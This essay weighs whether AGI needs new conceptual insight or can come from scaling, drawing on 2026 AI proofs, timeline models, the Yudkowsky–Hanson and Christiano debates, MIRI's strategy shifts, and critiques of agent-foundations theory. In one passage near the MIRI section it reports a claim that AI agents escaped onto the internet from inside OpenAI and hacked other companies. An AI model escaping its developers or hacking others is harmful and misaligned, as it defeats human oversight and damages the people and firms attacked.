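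People were making progress on the problem too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread. But few expected a full proof soon. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in January he expected it to take another 10 to 20 years. He jokes that AI, unlike most mathematicians, is "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly.

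More results followed in November. Anthropic's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI, on the same day, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem open since the late 1970s. The two proofs gave different bounds. A day later, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for multiplying large matrices is exactly 9/4. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3, taking about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by the proof that no method can do better than 9/4, because he had not expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

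These systems can therefore produce new ideas, at least by the standards mathematicians use for one another. This refutes the general form of Cao's claim but leaves Sutskever's complaint largely intact, because mathematics, like Go, allows almost unlimited practice with automatic checking. People also chose nearly all the questions and had spent decades making them precise. As with the 2026 loss figures, an unpublished idea about learning could be behind the results.

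### When scaling produces the insight

The old dispute treated insight as the work of people, separate from the scale that money could buy. If computation can now produce insights, AGI might require a new paradigm and still come from scaling, because scaled-up systems could find that paradigm. Transformer mentions that some in the field speculate about this possibility.

Mathematics alone gives it limited support. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so the 9/4 result is formally an insight about AI. But an exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices grow without limit, and earlier algorithms with record exponents were too slow to use at practical sizes. METR's estimate that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is better evidence, but it mostly concerns faster progress with known kinds of method, not a new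 way of learning.

A system looking for a new paradigm, unlike one proving a theorem, has no given statement to prove and no checker that can confirm an idea will lead to AGI. The main test is to train a large model and see whether the idea works. Choosing which idea deserves a large experiment is the kind of judgement on which the models METR tested were weakest.

Slow experiments also limit how much a fast researcher can help. Suppose the search for a new paradigm would take people T years, that a fraction f of this is waiting for training runs, and that AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s. The search then takes

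T × (f + (1 − f)/s)

In a hypothetical case where the work would take 10 years and runs account for 30 percent of that time, making everything else 10 times faster would cut the total to 3.7 years. Speeding up the rest even more could not bring the total below 3 years unless someone also found a way to need fewer or shorter runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks evidence from Anthropic rules out the most pessimistic version of this argument, because more AI labour sped up research there without a matching acceleration in computation. He still thinks computation could plausibly become a bottleneck later, particularly if new algorithms show their value only at new scales.

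### Would a missing paradigm bring much delay?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander disputed the common inference that if language models cannot become AGI, then AGI must be far away. He asked how large the missing idea must be and how long advances of that size usually take, without arguing that language models will be enough.

Alexander reasoned that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Most critics think the mistake came with language models, so reaching AGI would take a new idea as important as the transformer, or at worst one as important as deep learning. He estimated the wait using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. He dated the transformer to 2017 and deep learning to 2010, which gave median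 waits of 9 years for an idea as important as the transformer and 16 for one as important as deep learning. His 25th percentile estimates were 3 and 5 years, about as soon as people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will come.

These numbers follow from a simple formula. If a paradigm is A years old, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is

P(wait > t) = A / (A + t)

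For A = 9, this gives a 25 percent chance of success within 3 years, 50 percent within 9, 75 percent within 27 and 90 percent within 81. Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound, because the field has more researchers than ever and AI is starting to help them. But it hardly works as a bound, since it leaves a 10 percent chance of no success by 2107.

The formula is the Pareto distribution that the Median Group used in 2018, with an exponent of 1 and years in place of insights. An exponent of 2 would shorten the median wait for another transformer from 9 years to under 4, while an exponent of ½ would lengthen it to 27. There are too few past paradigms to tell which exponent is right. The choice of landmarks is just as uncertain. Alexander's list also includes chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024, and treating reasoning as the relevant kind of advance would give a median of 2 years.

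A more serious weakness is that the calculation gives the time until the next advance of a certain size, not the particular advance that AGI needs. The next paradigm might improve video generation and leave Sutskever's problem unsolved. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said on a podcast that there is a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. If AGI needs two advances, one after the other, and each follows the formula with A = 9, the chance of both within 3 years is about 4 percent, not 25 percent.

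Alexander also expected a new paradigm to spread quickly once found. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributed most of that to scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He is probably right that computation would cause less delay than before, but data could still cause plenty. The head of one world-model company told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. These models need recordings of ordinary activity, which are much harder to collect than text, and startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. A system that learns by acting in the physical world might also need time that more chips can't replace. A new architecture would also bring its own engineering problems at large scale, as the transformer did.

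The last step in Alexander's argument was that if scaling stalls, laboratories will spend "a few months of confusion" trying proposals they already have, and progress will continue from where it stopped. There are many such proposals. LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised more than $1 billion. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, wants systems to learn entirely from experience. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. Recent history also partly supports Alexander, since reasoning training arrived at about the time larger pretrained models began to disappoint. But OpenAI's pretraining loss then hardly moved for about two years, which is a long time for a company with so much money and talent.

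Having many proposals helps only if one of them is right and a laboratory can recognise it. If the right one looks unimpressive below a certain scale, each serious trial could require a frontier-sized budget, and a company might abandon it too early. Alexander himself notes that laboratories will not risk pursuing alternatives while language models keep improving, so the alternatives will be less developed when someone needs them.

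A new paradigm also might not progress at the old rate. It could start well behind language models and take years to catch up. Byrnes instead expects that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research will take it to superintelligence. If he is right, Alexander could be allowing too little time for the discovery and far too much for everything after it. The argument that AGI needs a missing idea would then be a reason to expect less warning, even if it was also a reason to expect AGI later.

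## How did theory-first researchers change their views and plans?

Yudkowsky has said that simple AI systems gained more from scaling than he expected, and in 2024 MIRI parted with its agent-foundations team. When the researchers explained their change of plans, they treated scaling mainly as something that left them less time, not as a refutation of the case for theory.

### A surprise about scaling

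In an online discussion of AGI with invited participants in September 2021, Yudkowsky said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalize, and how fast such systems improve with more computation. He was comparing events with his 2008 debate with Hanson, and thought the actual outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own position had been.

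GPT-3's uniform architecture supports Yudkowsky's position against Hanson, but the role of computation is harder to count in his favour because in 2008 he expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about how AI could advance quickly. He had told Hanson that fast gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design. By 2021 he could imagine developers scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without self-improvement. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would stay at that level for a while before any runaway improvement, though he was not sure this would help.

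The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar admission in a comment on *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). When a reader asked about an old interview in which he had guessed that self-improving AI was thousands of years away, Aaronson replied that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He used to think it stupid to expect human-level AI to appear once computers matched the brain's processing power, because somebody would still have to work out what to do with that power. He now thought this expectation contained more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000, although new ideas such as the transformer had also played a part.

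Aaronson added that Yudkowsky had said over a recent dinner that he had not predicted it either. By this account, Yudkowsky had worried about AGI in general, but not about the pure scaling of machine learning. The account is second-hand, but it fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2021.

According to Aaronson, the success of scaling convinced Yudkowsky that AGI would come even sooner than he had thought and that humanity was doomed. It convinced Aaronson himself that he should start worrying, so he took a year's leave to work at OpenAI on the theoretical foundations of AI safety.

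Bill Benzon, another commenter on the post, doubted that GPT-3's unexpected success was much evidence of how close AGI was. In *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he compared the problem to a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that works only if every bulb does. OpenAI might have replaced a hundred bad bulbs by building GPT-3, but nobody knew how many were left. Benzon was right that an unexpected success does not show how much work remains. But his analogy assumes that researchers must fix each fault separately, and GPT-3 was surprising because one method supplied many abilities at once.

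### The 2021 exchange with Christiano

Later in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued with Christiano about how abruptly AGI would arrive. The transcript of a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky shows how much of his earlier view Yudkowsky still held after GPT-3.

Yudkowsky and Christiano first disagreed about AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky treated as evidence that AI can jump ahead suddenly. Christiano tried to measure the jump. Before DeepMind's work, Go programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating based on who beats whom). DeepMind rated its strongest program about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate, so DeepMind was about 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano adjusted for faster hardware and for self-play, which exaggerates rating differences, and settled on about 10 years, twice his first estimate.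 He still did not think AGI would arrive in the same way, because very few people had been working on Go before DeepMind invested in it.

Christiano argued that inventions start small and have little effect on the world until many people have improved them. By then they behave like an industry, with steady investment and fairly predictable returns. He thought deep learning had reached this stage. New ideas increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size, and more and more people could see what to do next.

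Yudkowsky replied that he "sure wasn't imagining there was a roadmap to AGI". He expected AGI to be a single invention that has its effects only once it is complete. He compared it to an artificial bacterium, where having 95 percent of the technology for a self-replicating organism does not bring even 10 percent of the impact. He thought GPT-3 had very few uses because it was not quite right and not quite complete, like a self-driving car that can handle 99 percent of road situations. Christiano offered the simpler explanation that GPT-3 was still really dumb. When Yudkowsky asked whether any metric captured the change in quality that people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had also spent about 100 times as much.

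Language models have since followed Christiano's description more closely than Yudkowsky's. Companies invested because they could predict the returns, and they had paying customers for their models well before anyone had built AGI. Yudkowsky could answer that his claim was about a threshold nobody has crossed yet. Christiano complained at the time that such a claim gave him nothing to check before the threshold, and he kept asking Yudkowsky for a short-term prediction on which they differed.

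### Why computation alone does not date AGI

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. It mainly criticized a 2020 draft report in which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system.

Cotra's method compares how much computation training would require with how much developers could buy. In simplified form, the waiting time is

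t = log(R/B) / log(g)

where R is the computation required with today's methods, B is the largest affordable training run today, and g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. The difficulty is R. Cotra took several estimates from biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ operations. Her estimate for the whole of evolution was around 10⁴¹. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the choice between these two numbers moves the date by 17 years. If it only doubles each year, the choice moves the date by 56 years. Cotra spread her probability over several such estimates, and her median date was around 2050.

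Yudkowsky objected that none of these numbers measures how much computation an AI would need, because an AI would use it differently from a brain or natural selection. As an analogy, he noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should have arrived when computers could first draw 20 watts. He also recalled that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's processing power to forecast human-level machines by about 2010.

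Conceptual insight matters in his argument because R depends on how well people understand what they are building. A new method could lower R by many orders of magnitude, and nobody can predict from a trend in computation when someone will find that method. The argument does not imply that AGI is far away. Yudkowsky disliked naming years, but he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. The argument also allows that existing methods will be enough, in which case R would be a property of those methods and scaling experiments could help to estimate it. It is strongest against forecasts based only on a biological number. By 2021 researchers also had scaling laws for transformers, though these predict only loss.

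### Scoring the debate with Hanson

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn went back through some 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and related writings from 2008 to 2013. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* picks out predictions that later events could test, and asks which man's readers would have been more surprised by those events. The five clearest cases were:

| Yudkowsky's position | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
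|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, was not promising | Yudkowsky |
| AI would come before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, though both men were very uncertain |
| AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project would not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms would matter much more than computation | Hanson |

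1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

In the debate, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson expected success to come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, fits Hanson's description well, since its main ingredients were already known and its designers used graphics chips to train a much larger network. Yudkowsky later said that AI research relied on huge amounts of computation because of researchers' own cognitive limitations. He may be right, but nobody can test that claim without finding a method that needs less computation.

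Predictions about the number of insights needed were harder to score. Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights, or possibly just one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. Hanson had expected thousands of small improvements. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

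Several commenters disagreed. One argued that the key insight behind the transformer was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in the amount of computation and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new insights. On this view, the hundred little things were unnecessary complications of a first attempt.

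Another commenter imagined sending modern chips back to 2008 and argued that researchers would still need many years to invent something like GPT-3. If they instead received the recipe for a small GPT model, they could get it working within a year on hardware they had or could quickly build. The commenter concluded that researchers' time had been the limit, which favoured Yudkowsky. 1a3orn replied by asking what important system had worked without a lot of computation. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues weaken the commenter's argument, because they show that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the training budget. Researchers in 2008 would have gained from the recipe, but much less than researchers do today.

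The commenters also compared the 44-fold gain in efficiency since AlexNet with the growth in computation used for a large training run, which was more than 10,000-fold over roughly the same years. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms would account for at most 29 percent of the combined gain. One commenter thought the factor of 44 was misleading because it measured improvement on a single narrow task.

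Another participant split the credit between Yudkowsky and Hanson, which fits the evidence better than naming an overall winner. Yudkowsky was clearly more accurate about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson about the importance of computation, enormous capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The transformer is a simple idea of the kind Yudkowsky hoped for, but developers needed the hardware Hanson emphasized and many small improvements to get its full value.

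### MIRI gives up its research push

MIRI's plans began to change before most of these discussions. In December 2020 Soares announced that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017, which included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They were still looking for a replacement.

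MIRI continued to support this research and agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In mid-2022 Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, explained why its leaders were no longer focusing on either. As he understood their view, the research had produced some results, but too slowly for the time they thought was left. They still considered it very useful for hundreds of people to try different approaches to alignment. Bensinger noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had not checked his account.

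Yudkowsky's public tone was much darker. In a post on 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky began it by stating that humanity would not solve the alignment problem or even try very hard.

In January 2024 MIRI made broad public communication and policy change its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, said that the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. The majority leader had opened a US Senate meeting by asking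 participants for their probability of doom.

Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the change. One argued in a footnote to the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage. They wanted more experimental work, along with theoretical frameworks based on agent foundations that could help governments write safety standards.

The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Its members, including Scott Garrabrant, planned to continue as independent researchers. MIRI praised their work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time, because AI capabilities were advancing so fast. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against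 both.

A lack of money does not seem to explain the decision. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions had left it with enough money. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, and more in 2025.

Readers of the announcement saw a tension in MIRI's plan, because a government pause on AI would be valuable mainly for giving researchers time to solve problems like those the team had been studying. One reader asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor that work. Bensinger answered that MIRI still funded some alignment research and was glad the team existed, but that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. His answer explains MIRI's priorities but not who should prepare for the pause MIRI wants.

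### Did scaling refute the case for theory?

MIRI attributed its changes of plan to slow progress, short timelines, the difficulty of alignment and, from 2023, a better chance of political action. It did not say in any of these explanations that scaling had shown theory to be unnecessary.

Scaling still had a large indirect effect. In the January 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. For some of them, this made it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. This is the clearest sign in MIRI's official statements of a change of mind about whether AGI needs new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in less than ten years. The median was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

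Yudkowsky and Soares moved in the opposite direction on aligning AGI. By 2024 they thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They preferred to make people smarter first, for example by running emulations of human brains on computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter people. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (reported in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). This warning makes sense only if current techniques might be enough to build superintelligence. The book also compares AI development to alchemy, because companies are building software they do not understand (reported in Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give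 doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

MIRI gave up the claim that theory should come first, at least for its own work, because its leaders stopped expecting theorists to produce results soon enough for developers to use. They turned to asking governments to stop frontier AI development. If they had instead decided that scaling made alignment an ordinary engineering problem, they would have had a reason to start running experiments on language models.

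Soares admitted a failure in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, which counts against the suspicion that MIRI used short timelines to hide that its programme had failed on its merits. But he did not say how much more time the 2017 research would have needed, or whether any amount would have been enough. MIRI's record is therefore better evidence of how slowly its own projects advanced than of what other theoretical research could achieve.

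### Where the work continues

The members of the agent-foundations team faced practical problems when they became independent. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, had been out of work for a little over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. He had spent much of that year on MIRI's decision process and on applications for grants and jobs. He had not secured funding, so he invited readers to support him directly through Patreon.

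One supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against the split, but changed their mind after talking to the team's members. The supporter thought the researchers would be freer to set their own agendas in an organisation whose leaders believed in the work. The most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella body for individual researchers, since the team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. The supporter also thought such research was worth continuing even if timelines are short, because capable AI systems might soon speed it up and someone would have to be ready to direct them.

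MIRI now works mostly on persuasion. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a running commentary on AI news that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, hoping to interest readers who do not yet think about extinction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, September 2026) cites AI agents that escaped onto the internet from inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies. This kind of evidence is a marked change for MIRI's leaders from 2018, when Soares had little to offer outsiders except abstract arguments. Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

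Some theorists outside MIRI have changed course much less. Byrnes, for example, still expects AGI to come from a brain-like learning algorithm. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published on 4 December, he says he is working on the same threat he has written about since 2019. His reason for doing theory therefore still depends on AGI needing an idea that today's developers do not have.

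The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has a different reason. Its founders, who include cryptographers, argue that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that an important class of failures is absent. They want to define safety properties precisely, then design mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. Cryptographers did this for secrecy. Under one standard definition, an encryption scheme is secure if no efficient eavesdropper can guess noticeably better than chance which of two messages a ciphertext contains. MIRI's definition of a logical inductor has a similar form, but RESI's programme also includes working demonstrations in real systems.

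## Does alignment theory matter less if AGI comes from scaling?

MIRI parted with its agent-foundations team because its leaders expected the results to come too late. Other critics object that agent foundations describes a kind of machine nobody is building, a problem that more time would not solve. *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a forum post written soon after GPT-3 by someone who disclaimed any expertise, contains an early version of this objection. It argues that if scaling works and the big laboratories all adopt OpenAI's strategy, AGI will probably be prosaic, and most approaches like MIRI's will not help to align it.

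### The argument for irrelevance

Standard decision theory shows what sort of machine the critics have in mind. An ideal agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

The sum runs over possible outcomes w. P is the agent's model of the world, and U measures how much the agent wants each outcome. Because P and U are separate, an engineer could replace U and leave P alone, and the agent would know the same facts but pursue a different goal. AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an extreme example of this design. Its world model includes every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^−n, so that simpler explanations count for more. AIXI can be written in a line or two of mathematics, but no computer could run it.

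The argument for irrelevance has three steps:

1. Agent foundations assumed that advanced AI would have a decision procedure that is separate from its world model, much shorter than that model, and simple enough for people to understand.
2. A large language model has no such part. What it knows and how it decides are mixed together in the same parameters, and it learns even concepts like "hypothesis" and "cause" during training. As models grow, their decisions get harder to follow and do not settle into a simple formula.
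3. The theory therefore does not apply to an AGI that developers get by scaling language models.

Step 1 is right about what MIRI wanted. Its first agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, sought an agent architecture that would reliably pursue whatever objectives people gave it. But MIRI did not predict that developers would build one if left to themselves. In October 2016, Soares wrote for MIRI that smarter-than-human AI could have a very wide range of designs, and that people could align only a small part of that range. He hoped theory would inspire new techniques that let the first AGI developers choose among designs that were easier to understand.

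In an account of MIRI's motives announced in MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Jessica Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which they don't. AlphaGo's search through possible moves is top-level reasoning, and whatever its network does to judge a move is subsystem reasoning. The fear was that, by default, the first extremely powerful AI systems would do their best planning in subsystems, in pursuit of goals nobody had chosen. A language model is close to an extreme case of subsystem reasoning, because its designers understand the training algorithm but little of what the trained network does.

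Soares said he would be much less worried if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable AI. So the opacity of language models is roughly what MIRI warned about. It counts much more against MIRI's plan to steer developers towards other designs than against its forecast.

Step 2 goes a little beyond the evidence. Nobody can take the decision procedure out of one language model and attach it to another, but a decision procedure could still exist in a tangled form that people have yet to identify. For example, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network that learned Othello from lists of moves, even though nobody had designed one into it.

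There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a short one exists. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved that no powerful and fully general predictor can be simple. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program gets every digit wrong, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because a few extra lines of code turn the program into one that generates the sequence. A program that could learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. This limits hopes for a practical version of AIXI. It is less of a problem for theories about our own world, which is not arranged to defeat a particular predictor. For example, the short program that trains a language model does very well on human text.

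The last step is the weakest, because a theory can apply to a system even if no part of the system corresponds to the theory's terms. No part of a gas corresponds to its temperature, but physicists use temperature to predict what the gas will do without following every molecule. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, has said he wants a theory of agents that predicts in roughly this way. This possibility doesn't help agent foundations much until somebody shows that one of its theories can make such predictions about neural networks.

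### Four ways theory could help

Critics and defenders of alignment theory often have different ideas of how it would help. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for its work on describing reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Scaling affects these arguments differently.

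| Case | What theorists would have to provide | Effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Insight into some possible failures, such as those caused by flawed decision procedures | Survives, but gives no reason to put theory first |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | Survives if the concepts fit learned systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned AGI from the ground up | Mostly fails unless developers give up the present method |
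| Prediction | A theory exact enough to say roughly what any given agent will do | Survives as an aim, but is extremely hard to achieve |

Rice and Manheim distinguish precise specification from prediction in logical terms. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, while prediction requires a theory that does this for all advanced systems.

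If AGI comes from scaling, companies will probably not build the one system that theorists understand. Precise specification would not be much use unless a company abandoned a method that works, or governments stopped everyone from using it. But prediction may even become slightly easier, since theorists would need to cover only the kinds of agents that training produces, not every conceivable agent.

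The argument for irrelevance therefore weakens the case for precise specification most. Rice and Manheim found that Abram Demski at MIRI thought people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, though he did not necessarily say he was working towards this. Wentworth made the prediction case, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who did, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI.

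Deconfusion requires less, but more steps have to succeed before it has any benefit. A clearer concept of agency might lead to a better account of trained networks, which might lead to a safety method, which a company might then apply correctly to a particular model. If each of four such steps had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of succeeding, all four would succeed only 24 percent of the time. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two more levels of theory on top of it, as physicists can with the laws of mechanics. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected that MIRI's theories would never be that precise.

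Rice and Manheim argue that theory deserves priority only if AI safety matters, at least one of the last three cases holds, and safety research on machine learning systems is unlikely to succeed. Scaling also affects the third condition, because it lets researchers test safety methods on AGI's smaller predecessors. Theory could then lose its priority even if it applied fully to AGI.

### Dewey's 2017 critique

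Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, made both points about highly reliable agent design in 2017. He accepted much of MIRI's case, agreeing that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of an advanced AI that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's approach would produce that description.

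Dewey knew of no case where somebody had used a complete set of axioms about reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Even AIXI, the obvious candidate, had not been used that way. Any practical system would also have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Logical induction has this problem because its guarantees are about where prices settle in the long run, while a developer needs to know what a system will do next week.

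The approach also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and its technical advisers read them too. Dewey and his colleagues got the impression from the reviews that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical work, though some reviewers found parts of it novel and impressive.

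Dewey gave the research about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. He lowered the figure to about 10 percent after accounting for other approaches, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted somebody to fund the work, partly because few others would.

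Dewey's hope for the theory rested largely on the possibility that advanced AI would differ from the systems of 2017. He thought the theory especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would then probably resemble existing machine learning. By his own reasoning, the success of language models should have lowered his hopes for it. His preferred alternative has also done well commercially, since developers train language models on human writing and then on human ratings. But Dewey wanted people to endorse the steps of a system's reasoning, and much of the recent progress comes from rewarding correct final answers, which a model can reach by steps no person would endorse.

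Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test of basic theory, because it combined ideas the field was already using. He pointed instead to the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing, Thomas Bayes and Judea Pearl. He also compared the mistakes he feared to a decision by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This small choice was still causing security holes decades later, which illustrates how hard an early mistake can be to undo. But programmers learned about the mistake from those security holes, which supports Dewey's expectation that researchers would learn what they needed to understand from early failures.

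### The case for theory in a world of trained networks

Defenders of agent foundations mostly reply that they never meant to supply components for AGI. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) compared the field to the study of computation. When Turing worked out his theory in 1936, nobody had built a general-purpose electronic computer, yet his results apply to every computer built since, whatever its parts. If agency similarly doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, a theory of agency will apply to neural networks.

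Altair also said he runs no experiments because powerful agents do not exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and he thinks current models do not show the behaviour he wants to understand. He believes people already have the information they need but have failed to understand it.

One reader of the post replied that people remember Turing because his theory succeeded, and forget the far larger body of elegant mathematics that never had a practical use. The reader added that computation may be unusually easy to formalize. The reader's main argument was that humans and language models are both partly agent-like and anyone can study them. The reader therefore doubted that a theory of agency that explains neither would describe the first AGI. Another reader, aysja, responded that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few conceptual advances, such as Galileo's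 and Einstein's, account for a very large share of scientific progress. The first reader answered that those ideas lasted because scientists tested them.

Theorists can start from mathematics and still ask what their results imply for existing models. If they had to choose between the two, I would side with the critic here. Altair admits that the field is unsure which mathematical objects to study, which makes checking results against existing models more useful.

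Other defenders argue that understanding is more necessary if AGI comes from an opaque process like scaling. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* notes that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition but failed, and that most of their successors build enormous networks without trying to understand minds. If so, an AGI could arrive without anyone knowing how it thinks, and good theory would matter more than if building the AGI had required understanding it.

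This shows that we need understanding, but not that theorists can provide it. Security engineers usually make software safe by restricting how people write it. Proving anything about a program written without such restrictions is much harder, and can be hard even for a tiny program. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Mathematicians have tried for decades without settling whether every starting number eventually leads to 1. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters might have many properties that are this hard to prove. Theorists might then be able to explain why nobody can verify such a system, which would be a good argument against building it but would be of little help to a company that already has.

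A more ambitious reply is that capable systems tend to behave like the idealized agents that theorists study, whatever they look like inside. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar each time to swap what it has for what it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to get C, then B, then A again, and has lost 3 dollars for nothing. Training that rewards profit would tend to remove this pattern. The more such training the agent received, the more it would behave as if it were maximizing a consistent utility function, even if no part of it stores one.

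But training removes only the inconsistencies that hurt performance during training. An agent that never meets a trader offering all three swaps can keep its circular preferences indefinitely. We also can't infer an agent's values from its consistency, and almost any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function if the function is odd enough. Training may tend to make agents more consistent, but that tendency is a poor basis for predicting what a particular model will do unless we measure how consistent the model has become.

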